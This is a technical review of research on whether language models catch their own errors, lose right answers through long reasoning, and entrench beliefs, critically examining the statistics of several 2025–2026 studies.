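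To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though the test problems were mostly about mathematics and fewer than 2% of the traces were. This suggests that the model learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than the mathematics it needed. Reasoning models have already had this kind of training, and most show little or no blind spot. But one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

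Most of the errors behind the 64.5% figure were planted, so it does not estimate how many mistakes models overlook in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the apparent speaker is not enough for most natural mistakes. The uncaught errors may include some that the model lacks the knowledge to fix, such as those it would make again in every fresh sample.

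### Do the findings conflict?

Tsui and Ni may seem to disagree about whether ownership matters because their experiments give the model different tasks. In Ni's replay experiment, the model always has to give a new answer, and after a replay the prompt asks whether to keep or change the old one. In Tsui's experiment, nobody asks the model to reconsider. It can end its reply when the error is in its own turn, but when the error is in the user's message it has to write a reply, and commenting on the mistake is an obvious way to begin.

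The blind spot therefore largely measures whether a model starts checking, while Ni measures how the earlier text affects the answer once the model has been asked to reconsider. The effect of "Wait" supports this reading, because adding it removes most of the blind spot even though the error stays in the model's own turn. If the model were keeping the error because it had made it, one added word should not make so much difference.

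Tsui limits the claim to conversational role because moving a sentence from the model's turn to the user's changes both who seems to have written it and when the model has to respond. Role does affect the model's internal activity. Tsui measured the average difference in this activity between the two positions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Subtracting that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn made it correct more errors. "Wait" barely changed internal activity along the same direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

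*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in ratings. Models rate work more favourably when it appears in their own turn, especially if they actually wrote it. Just telling them that they wrote it makes little difference.

The experiments are compatible, but they don't rule out ownership as a cause. A worked answer influences the model no matter who seems to have written it, and an ordinary chat model often won't check its own turn unless something prompts it to. Kumaran and colleagues' result with bare answers is the best evidence that ownership has a further effect, but it comes mainly from one 12-billion-parameter model.

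### Reviewing in a fresh session

If earlier text makes errors harder to catch, a model might review its work better without that text. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work, a mixture of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them under four conditions:

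| What the reviewer could see | Errors found per piece, out of 5 | False alarms per piece | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished piece, in a fresh session | 1.4 | 3.1 | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced it | 1.4 | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| The original request and the piece, in a fresh session | 1.1 | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| The whole session and a first review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7% |

The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were correct. A review in a fresh session clearly scored higher than a second review in the original session. The difference between a fresh-session review and a single review in the original session was only 1.5 points and was not reliable.

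The single reviews test more directly whether seeing how it produced the work makes a model a worse reviewer, and they provide little evidence that it does. The second review in the original session had an additional disadvantage, because the model could also see its first review. It may have scored low because the model was influenced by its earlier judgement, or because it tried to report something new when few real errors were left to find. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

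The first version of Song's paper claimed a general advantage for fresh sessions. The revised version withdraws that claim after excluding one of the three runs of single reviews in the original session, because most of that run's recorded findings also appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. In the remaining comparison, the model reviewed the Korean-language work in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones. This could have helped the fresh sessions if the model reasons better in English, or hurt them because the scoring program compared their reports with Korean descriptions of the errors.

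Hiding the earlier answer also does harm when that answer was right and the new information is bad. In an experiment by Ziang Ni and Peng Zou, hiding an agent's earlier answer nearly doubled how often it adopted a wrong majority's answer. A fresh session removes the anchoring effect of the earlier answer, along with any good reasoning that would have helped the model resist a bad argument.

### Asking a model to correct itself

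In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that asking them to try could make their answers worse. Outside feedback can be a failed software test or being told that an answer is wrong. Being told is very informative, because a model that retries only its wrong answers can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

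The claim was about models that didn't yet write long chains of thought before answering. Reasoning models now correct many planted errors without being told that anything is wrong, and Kang and colleagues' stopping experiment suggests that re-examination removes about a fifth of Qwen3-8B's errors in mathematics. So it is no longer true in general that language models can't correct themselves, though they still do much worse on some tasks, even with more help than Huang and colleagues' standard allows.

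*Illusions of reflection* had eight models write original trick questions, which three language models judged. The eight models learned which of their questions had failed, wrote a critique of each failure and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

This gain doesn't show that the critiques worked. The models retried only the questions they had failed, so the score could rise but not fall, and even random retries would have helped. One of the four methods was a plain retry with no critique, and it did about as well as two of the three methods that used one. The third, in which the model explained what had gone wrong, did somewhat better on average, but its advantage wasn't statistically significant in six of the eight models.

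When a retry failed, it repeated the earlier fault 85.4% of the time. Some kinds of failure were so common that 74.7% would have matched even if the failures had been drawn at random from the same mixture. The excess of about 11 points is real, but it is much weaker evidence that the model clings to its mistakes than the 85.4% rate appears to be.

In one example, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake. It wrote, incorrectly, that the riddle was not part of the published tests. After the failure, it chose the same riddle again and gave the same justification. Its prompt included an instruction not to copy, which it mentioned in its reasoning, but it did not check the riddle against the published questions, which models can list when asked directly.

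## How often does a model reason its way out of a right answer?

Some researchers think long chains of reasoning turn right answers into wrong ones often enough to make extended reasoning counterproductive. Others find that models rarely change a right answer to a wrong one, and that much of the apparent decline in accuracy comes from comparing different sets of chains.

### The case against long reasoning

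*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models with fixed reasoning lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model started to finish early, the researchers added "Wait" to its text to keep it going, and when it reached the limit they made it answer. On 60 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The other model, s1-32B, peaked at 47.6% and fell to 45.8% at 16,000.

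The evidence for the rise is much stronger than the evidence for the fall. On a 60-problem test, each problem is worth 1.7 points, so a drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* also counts individual changes of answer, but these counts deserve little weight because they are inconsistent with the paper's other claims. From 12,000 tokens onwards, it reports 79 losses and 24 corrections for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and a net loss of 55 answers doesn't fit a fall of half a problem. The paper also describes each count as a total from the given budget up to 16,000 tokens. Those totals can't grow as the starting budget rises, but the reported losses grow from 31 to 83.

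The team also read 80 randomly chosen losses. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had decided it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198. In 16 cases the model tried a second valid method and made an error, and in 10 the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason. The added "Wait" may have prompted some of the reconsidering, as it did in Tsui's tests.

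*Thinking Past the Answer* defines the problem more precisely. Its authors split each chain into lines and force an answer before the first line and after every later one. If any forced answer is right but the final answer is wrong, they call the chain harmful overthinking. If the final answer is also right, the extra text is merely verbose. Their results for two language models were:

| Model and test | Final answer right | Right at some point, wrong at the end | Right if stopped at the first right answer |
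|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

By this measure, Qwen3 had reached the right answer at some point in half of its failures on GPQA and four-fifths of its failures on AIME. But a chain counts even if the right answer appears only once, and Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged about 125 lines, so each had many chances to include it. If a model's forced answers were random guesses among four options, four independent guesses would include the right one 68% of the time.

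The paper responds that if luck were the cause, harmful overthinking would be more common on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. In its experiments with models that reason about images, the rate was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on questions without options. This makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, although the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty. The result also doesn't show that the model had settled on the right answer before losing it.

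### Stopping now or finishing

Zhou, Rong and Lin, a different team from the one behind *When More Thinking Hurts*, compare the chance that a model's answer is right if it answers immediately (the stop-now probability) with the chance that its final answer will be right if it keeps reasoning until it answers or runs out of tokens (the finishing probability). They call these the "commitment" and the "verdict". The accuracy gained by stopping is

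value of stopping = stop-now probability − finishing probability.

If the two are 0.9 and 0.7, stopping gains 20 points on average.

This gap also equals the expected fall in the stop-now probability over the rest of the chain. At the end, the current answer is the final answer, so the stop-now probability is 1 or 0. The average of that last value over all the ways the chain might continue is the finishing probability. So in this example the stop-now probability must fall by 0.2 on average by the end, although it may rise and fall along the way.

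Researchers often train probes to predict whether a chain of reasoning will end in a correct answer. Even a perfect probe of this kind couldn't reveal whether further reasoning does harm. Suppose a model holds the right answer until its last step, when it has a 30% chance of abandoning it. A perfect forecast stays at 0.7 until that step, then rises to 1 with probability 0.7 or falls to 0 with probability 0.3, for an average change of zero. Now suppose another model holds a wrong answer until its last step, when it has a 70% chance of correcting it. The forecast behaves the same way, even though the first model should have stopped early and the second was right to continue.

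The forecast has the martingale property because it already accounts for any damage the remaining reasoning will do, so a steady forecast of success is not evidence that more reasoning is harmless. Trained probes only approximate such a forecast. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that their probe for the final result drifted predictably, about as much as their probe for the current answer, and they couldn't establish why. Their best evidence comes from running the reasoning chains, not from the probes.

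### What happens after a right answer

To measure the value of stopping, researchers can record the answer a model would give at some point in a chain, then let it finish from there several times. Zhou, Rong and Lin did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. They forced an answer every 512 tokens and took the first point in each chain, up to 2,048 tokens, where the forced answer was right, which gave 379 points. They ignored how the original chains had ended, because picking chains that had failed would exaggerate the harm of continuing.

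They ran four new continuations from each of the 379 points, and 96.4% ended with the right answer, an average loss of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 points. One lost it at 18 points, two or three lost it at 10, and all four lost it at 3.

This test starts only from right answers, so it can detect losses but not corrections. A larger set of runs includes both. The team sampled eight fresh chains for each of 367 problems from the three harder levels of MATH-500:

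| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right at one or more checks up to 2,048 tokens | 1,989 | 100 |
| Wrong at every check up to 2,048 tokens | 249 | 598 |

By reasoning to the end, the model kept 95% of the right answers it had reached early, losing 100, and solved 29% of the problems it had not answered correctly early, gaining 249. This comparison favors early stopping because it counts a problem as solved early if the answer was right at any of the early checks, and nobody could know in advance which check to use.

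Losses of a right answer cluster in a few problems. Five problems had such losses in five or more of their eight chains, whereas Zhou, Rong and Lin would expect no problem to have that many if every problem carried the same risk. The ten worst-affected problems accounted for 40% of all losses. Chance also matters. Of the 379 points, 12 came from chains that had originally ended wrong. New continuations from those 12 points kept the right answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the other points.

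Those 12 chains looked much worse in an earlier version of the test, where only 16% of continuations reached the right answer. That version used a different token limit and counted any continuation without a final answer as wrong. 76% of the continuations ran out of tokens before answering, so many of the apparent losses were just unfinished.

The loss rate also depends on what counts as having had the right answer. In the original runs, with one chain per problem, 2.7% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains had a right answer at an early check and a wrong one at the end, as did 3.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's chains on the harder problems. Requiring two right checks in a row lowers these rates to 2.2% and 1.1%. Counting every switch from right to wrong, at any point, raises them to about 10%, but most of those chains recover. In a matched set of 240 chains, checking every 256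 tokens instead of every 512 raised the number of losses from 5 to 7. So the much higher rates in *Thinking Past the Answer* are probably due partly to its line-by-line checks, as well as to its harder questions and different models.

A study that didn't force any answers supports the lower figure for this model. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the errors that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model made on MATH-500. The model failed 72 of the 500 problems and had reached the correct solution in 19 of those failures, which is 3.8% of all problems.

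### A planted correction

Zhou, Rong and Lin also tried to get the model to abandon right answers. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, they inserted a passage in which it appeared to admit an error, recheck its work and announce a wrong answer. In 60 of these cases, the model had given that same wrong answer to the problem in another run.

| | Without the planted correction | With it |
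|---|---|---|
| Right if forced to answer at once | 100% | 32.2% |
| Right if allowed to finish | 94.4% | 93.6% |

When forced to answer immediately, the model gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time, but when it kept reasoning, it ended with that answer in only 5.0% of cases. Its chance of being right if it stopped immediately had fallen sharply, while its chance of being right if it finished reasoning had barely changed, so continuing was the better choice. Someone who saw only the forced answers would have wrongly concluded that the model had abandoned the right answer.

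A vaguer insertion, which announced a mistake but gave no new answer, had little effect. Forced answers after the insertion were right 91.7% of the time. Finished chains were right 95.8% of the time with the insertion and 94.8% without it.

The model's recovery seems to conflict with Liao and colleagues' finding that a model often fails to overturn a wrong result in a nearly complete solution. The results probably differ because the model in the newer experiment could check the false correction against its own sound working, which remained above it in the chain. Liao and colleagues put the wrong result into the only working the model had.

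A model forced to answer early can also be wrong when it would have reached the right answer by continuing. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which equals −50. A tenth of the way through its chain, Qwen3-32B gave 50 when forced to answer, but all eight free continuations from the same point reached −50. Across MATH-500, forced answers at that stage were right on 34% of problems, while at least six of the eight continuations were right on 70%. A simpler reading than the paper's is that the model still had work to do, and was much more likely to be right if it finished than if it stopped there. Wang and Zhu instead describe the model as knowing an answer that it can't yet say.

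### Why accuracy falls among the chains still running

Researchers often plot accuracy against reasoning length using only the chains that haven't finished yet. Such a curve can fall even if no answer gets worse. Suppose a model attempts ten problems, six easy and four hard:

| | Chains still running | Right if forced to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1,000 tokens | 6 easy, 4 hard | 6 easy, 1 hard | 70% |
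| At 2,000 tokens | 4 hard | 2 hard | 50% |

Between the two checks, the easy chains finished with right answers and the model corrected one of the hard ones. It now has eight right answers instead of seven, but accuracy among the unfinished chains has dropped by 20 percentage points.

Zhou, Rong and Lin split any such change into two parts. The first is the change in accuracy for the chains still running at the later time, and only this part measures what further reasoning did to the answers. The four hard chains went from 25% to 50%, a gain of 25 points. The second part is the effect of dropping the finished chains from the average. At 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 70% for all ten chains but only 25% for the four that would still be running later, a difference of −45 points. The two parts add up to a change of −20 points.

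They applied this split to six small reasoning models on the harder MATH-500 problems. The changes below, in percentage points, are totals over four steps of 512 tokens, from 2,048 to 4,096:

| Model | Accuracy among unfinished chains | Change within the same chains | Effect of chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
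| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In five of the six models, accuracy among the unfinished chains fell while the answers in those chains improved. The same happened on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 tokens and the limit. The estimated change within chains was again positive (7.9 points), but the interval ran from −4.4 to 21.8, so a small decline is possible at those lengths.

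A similar issue affects comparisons between short and long finished chains. *When More Thinking Hurts* reports that when DeepSeek-R1-32B stopped on its own, it was right in 71.9% of chains shorter than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% of those longer than 12,000, but the long chains came mostly from harder problems. In Zhou, Rong and Lin's data, accuracy declined with length mainly because of the token limit. It fell by 9.1 points for every extra 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points once they excluded chains that had hit the limit. Comparing problems of the same difficulty level removed only about 8% of the original decline.

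However, this argument doesn't explain the main curve in *When More Thinking Hurts*, where each point covers the same 60 problems because every chain was pushed to the full budget. The small fall after 12,000 tokens may be real, but it measures what happens when a model is repeatedly prevented from stopping. Models that decide when to finish may not behave the same way.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares chains of different lengths for the same question, so the mix of problems doesn't change with length. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest when a chain was about as long as the average successful one or slightly shorter, and it fell for chains that were much shorter or much longer. Length made little difference on questions that were easy or nearly impossible for the model. So the difficulty of the question can't fully explain the link between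 long chains and errors. But errors may still cause the long chains, because a model that has already gone wrong may take longer to finish.

### How much could better stopping gain?

If models rarely lose right answers, even a perfect stopping rule can't add much accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin calculated the effect of a rule that is given the right answer and stops each chain at the first check where the model gives that answer. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Each gain came from just two chains, out of 110 for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. The rule's larger benefit was using 39% fewer tokens.

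None of the 44 practical rules tested on the smaller model raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. The model's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.5% when it stopped as soon as two consecutive checks agreed.

By contrast, perfect stopping in *Thinking Past the Answer* gains between 20 and 33 points on the two language-only tests. Perfect stopping uses the correct answer to decide when to stop, so it benefits from every lucky guess, and checking after each line gives it many more of them. A practical rule can't identify those guesses. Stopping the paper's image-reasoning models after the forced answer had stayed the same for five lines lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3% and raised the harmful overthinking rate from 10.1% to 18.4%. The ceiling of about two points is therefore specific to particular models, problems and spacing between checks, but a much higher ceiling may not be achievable in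 practice.

In other tests too, early stopping saves tokens more often than it improves accuracy. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, capped the share of all questions that early stopping could get wrong but full reasoning would get right. With the cap at 5%, their learned rule made Qwen3 models 2.4 to 2.9 points less accurate on mathematics than full reasoning did. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ten methods across five models and eight benchmarks and found that none was consistently best. They also stopped some chains at random points and found that answers switched between right and wrong more often than their model of sampling noise predicted, so some of the switching is not noise, though it is hard to exploit with current stopping rules.

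Wang and Zhu report a larger gain. Their method raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 82% to 86% and Qwen3-8B's from 76% to 81%, which they attribute to preventing overthinking. But the method samples eight fresh continuations at each of nine points, 72 in all, and returns an answer on which enough of them agree, rather than making the model answer from a partial chain. A version that stops at the first point with enough agreement left both accuracies unchanged. Both models also scored higher with thinking off (91% and 90%) than with it on, so their full chains may have been an unusually weak baseline.

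Training might help more than a stopping rule, since it could teach a model which kinds of re-examination to avoid. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) find candidate answers in the model's chain, then reward the text that leads to a right candidate and penalise the text that leads to a wrong one. Adding this to two standard training methods raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics tests by 0.5 points with the first method and 1.3 with the second. With the second method, the score rose by 4.1 points on one test and fell by 2.8 on another.

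### Where losses may be more common

Zhou, Rong and Lin give good reason to doubt that a falling accuracy curve shows harm, and good evidence that small reasoning models seldom lose right answers on problems like those in MATH-500. They tested only mathematics, and only models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also have little evidence on very hard mathematics. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a right answer early in only 12 of 120 chains. It lost none of those answers, but with so few cases, the true loss rate could be as high as about 25%.

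Compressing a model can make it lose right answers often. Engineers often save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. When Lotfi and colleagues stored the 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights in 3 bits each, its failures on MATH-500 rose from 72 to 265. In 139 of those failures it had reached the correct solution, so it lost or failed to deliver a right answer on 28% of all problems. The compressed model wrote more than four times as much text and used words like "Wait" and "But" more readily. Making such words less likely cut these errors by up to 58%, which suggests that the extra hesitation caused many of them. Milder compression doesn't always have this effect, since Zhou, Rong and Lin found a loss rate of 3.1% in the same model at 4 bits, using a different method.

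The answer also depends on the task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) finds that models stay accurate on standard arithmetic tests as their reasoning gets longer. It therefore introduces five tasks designed to reveal when longer reasoning makes performance worse, and finds that some models do decline on them. Tests on ordinary mathematics problems can't rule out such failures.

On factual questions, longer reasoning can lead a model to replace a justified "I don't know" with a wrong answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question on which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, considered a few possibilities at its low reasoning setting and declined to answer because it was unsure. With more reasoning, it recalled or invented details that supported its first idea, grew more confident and gave a wrong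 answer. A count of right answers lost to longer reasoning would not include this case.

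## Can the direction of a model's revisions be predicted from where it starts?

Researchers can count gains and losses only on questions with known answers. Many questions have no known answer when someone asks them, such as whether an event will happen next month or whether a conference should accept a paper. The martingale property still applies to these questions because it concerns only a thinker's earlier and later beliefs. The property fails if the starting belief predicts which way reasoning will move that belief, whatever the correct answer turns out to be.

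### The Martingale Score

He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this idea into a measurement. They record a starting belief b in each of many claims, subtract it from the later belief to get the change Δb, and fit a straight line:

Δb = M × b + c + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. With a bar marking an average over all the claims, ordinary least squares gives

M = Σ (Δb − Δb̄)(b − b̄) / Σ (b − b̄)².

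Suppose claims that start at 0.8 rise by 0.03 on average, and claims that start at 0.2 fall by 0.03. The changes differ by 0.06 and the starting points by 0.6, so M is 0.1. M is positive when beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment, and negative when they move back towards the middle. An M of zero is consistent with the norm but doesn't guarantee that the model meets it. If reasoning raised every belief by 0.1, M would be zero because the drift would appear only in the constant c, which M doesn't include.

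He and colleagues use a second language model, usually GPT-4o, as a judge to estimate the beliefs, because models often report their own confidence badly. The judge receives the question and the full list of reasoning steps, then gives a probability for each step and one for the moment before the first step. They instruct it to give its own view as an independent observer, so the score describes how the text changes a reader's beliefs. That matters to anyone who relies on such text, but it may differ from the answer probability or stated confidence of the model that wrote it.

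He et al. tested models on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people post views and invite counterarguments), and decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The six models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. Each model reasoned step by step with no extra prompt, with a prompt to think critically about its first opinion, and with a prompt to argue only for that opinion.

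The slope was positive in 51 of these 54 combinations of model, area and prompt. The reported mean slopes were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for contested opinions. The paper review figure seems to be an average of the slopes' absolute values. The mean with signs kept is 0.057.

These slopes are small, but each is for a single reasoning step. If a slope of 0.037 held at every step, two claims that start 0.2 apart would be about 0.29 apart after ten steps.

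The prompts had different effects in the three areas. Averaging the published slopes over the six models gives:

| | No extra prompt | Told to think critically | Told to argue one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Contested opinions | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

The critical-thinking prompt made little difference outside forecasting. The one-sided prompt is a useful check on the score because it instructs the model to do what the score is supposed to detect. It doubled the slope in forecasting, but it also produced all three negative slopes, in paper review. One-sided reasoning may have made most papers look like rejections. Papers that started at 0.8 and 0.4 would then both end near 0.2, and the slope would be negative because the first fell further. A very stubborn reasoner can therefore get a negative score.

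In forecasting, setups with larger slopes also made worse predictions. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For step-by-step reasoning, the Brier score on their fitted line is just under 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. This link is a correlation across setups, though they describe it as causal. It remains after they control for the model, prompt and area. They found no clear link in paper review, which they attribute to noise in the acceptance decisions.

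### A timid start or stubborn reasoning?

A positive score shows that the starting belief predicts the change, but not whether the starting belief or the final one is at fault. Suppose a model gives many claims a credence of 0.7, and 90% of them are true. It gives many others 0.3, and 10% of those are true. It then reasons perfectly and ends up certain of the truth in every case. The average credence rises by 0.2 to 0.9 in the first group and falls by 0.2 to 0.1 in the second. The slope is 0.4/0.4 = 1, far above anything He and colleagues report, even though the only error was in the starting credences, which were too close to 0.5.

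Where the truth eventually comes out, simple algebra separates the two faults. Writing the truth as 1 or 0,

later − start = (truth − start) + (later − truth).

The score is the slope of the left side on the starting belief, so it equals the sum of the slopes of the two brackets. The first bracket reflects errors in the starting belief, and the second reflects errors in the later belief that one could have foreseen from the start. Three invented models show how the parts combine:

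| | True, of claims starting at 0.7 and at 0.3 | Mean later belief | Part from the start | Part from the later belief | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid start, sound reasoning | 90% and 10% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sound start, entrenched reasoning | 70% and 30% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overconfident start, no change | 60% and 40% | 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two models have the same beliefs and the same score, but only the first should adopt its later credences. The third has a perfect score but stays overconfident.

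Two of He and colleagues' findings favour entrenchment over timid starts as the explanation for the slopes. First, setups with larger slopes made worse forecasts. If timid starts explained the slopes, these setups should have made better forecasts, because a larger slope would usually mean that reasoning had corrected more of the timidity. Second, the one-sided prompt raised the slope in forecasting, but reasoning under that prompt brought beliefs no closer to the truth.

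He and colleagues also found that beliefs on the whole moved slightly closer to the truth. A timid start could explain this small improvement, but so could entrenched reasoning, because the study measured closeness as the plain distance between the belief and 1 or 0, which rewards overconfidence. If 70% of the claims that start at 0.7 are true, their average distance from the truth is 0.42. Pushing them all to 0.9 for no reason cuts the distance to 0.34, but worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25.

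To tell whether the starting belief or the reasoning is at fault, one can group resolved forecasting questions by starting belief and compare the share that came true with the average belief before and after reasoning. If claims that start at 0.7 and end at 0.8 come true 70% of the time, the reasoning introduced the error, whereas if they come true 80% of the time, the starting belief was too low. He et al. had the outcomes needed for this comparison but don't report it. Contested opinions have no such outcomes, so the study's largest slopes, which are for those opinions, are also the hardest to interpret.

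DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, had the smallest slopes. On contested opinions its slope averaged 0.051, compared with 0.112 for the other five. He and colleagues say they have not studied reasoning models systematically, so the main result applies mostly to ordinary chat models from 2024 and 2025 that were prompted to think step by step.

### Errors in reading the beliefs

Random error in the starting belief pushes the slope down. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen back. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, work out the size of this effect. For a rational thinker, whose true slope is zero, the measured slope tends towards

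−σ² / (V + σ²),

where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the error. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.04, the result is about −0.04. Noise of that size would completely hide a real slope of 0.04, so He and colleagues' positive slopes could be underestimates.

Akke and colleagues correct for this by comparing each change with the reading before the current one, whose error plays no part in the change:

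M = Cov(b_next − b_now, b_before) / Cov(b_now, b_before).

They tested the correction on a simulated rational agent with noise added to its beliefs. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would have made the agent look irrational. The corrected slope was 0.002, with an interval that included zero.

The correction assumes that the errors at different steps are independent. In He and colleagues' study, the judge fills in every belief for a chain in a single reply, so a misreading at one step probably carries over to the next. The judge has also seen the later steps when it fills in the earlier beliefs. Its instructions are to use only the steps so far, but the conclusion may still influence its starting figure, which would push the slope up. Suppose one chain moves a reader from 0.5 to 0.9 and another moves the reader from 0.5 to 0.1. A judge that knows how each chain ends might mark the starts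 as 0.6 and 0.4. The higher start would then come before a rise and the lower start before a fall, although the reader began at 0.5 both times.

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2, one-step changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a fifth of the coming change leaks into the judge's starting figure, the judge will find a slope of 0.04 even in a perfectly rational reasoner. That is about the average slope in forecasting. Nobody has measured how much leakage there is, and agreement between judges doesn't rule it out, because they all did the same task. Other models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and two people's at 0.72 and 0.88. Showing the judge one more step at a time, in separate sessions, would remove the problem, and repeating each rating would show how large the random error is.

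### Does confidence grow faster than accuracy?

Other studies follow a model's confidence in its own answer as it reasons. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models that answer questions about images. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, they measured the probability of the model's final answer at each earlier point in its reasoning. That probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

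The rise alone doesn't violate the martingale property, because Welch and colleagues chose in hindsight which answer to track. Suppose a rational reasoner starts at 0.5 on each of two options, C and D, and ends at 0.9 on C half the time and 0.9 on D the other half. Its average final credence in C is 0.5, the same as at the start, so the martingale property holds. But its credence in whichever option wins always rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The similarity between the two curves is more informative, because it means that reasoning didn't widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

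Different measures of confidence changed in different ways when the same model reasoned on MathVista. The last three rows show how well each measure ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| Answer probability | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is right | 0.47 | 0.56 |
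| Agreement among ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 |

With reasoning, the model got more questions right, but its answer probability became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Welch and colleagues argue that the chain has usually reached a conclusion before the answer begins, so the probability mostly measures whether the answer fits the chain. They tested this on 3,900 questions from another set by blanking out every mention of the answer in the chain and measuring the answer's probability again. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On MathVista, blanking out the answer helped much less.

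In a further test on 200 problems, the model reasoned and answered several times in one conversation. After one round, its answer probability was close to 1. If this probability is a belief, the model had become nearly certain even though its only new input was its own text.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning also makes models overconfident in what they say about themselves. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning, then asked how confident it was. But the model was less overconfident with the most reasoning than with none. With no reasoning, it was right 46% of the time and its average confidence was about 95%, a gap of 49 points. With the most reasoning, it was right 74% of the time and its average confidence was about 98%, a gap of 24.5 points.

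The paper bases its claim on a different measure, calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within bands of similar confidence. It reports an error of 0.044 without reasoning and 0.015 with the most reasoning. These figures can't be right, because the average size of the gaps within bands can't be smaller than the overall gap, which was 0.49 and 0.245 respectively. Also, only 42% of the study's responses were usable, and a model that is unsure may be less likely to give a usable number.

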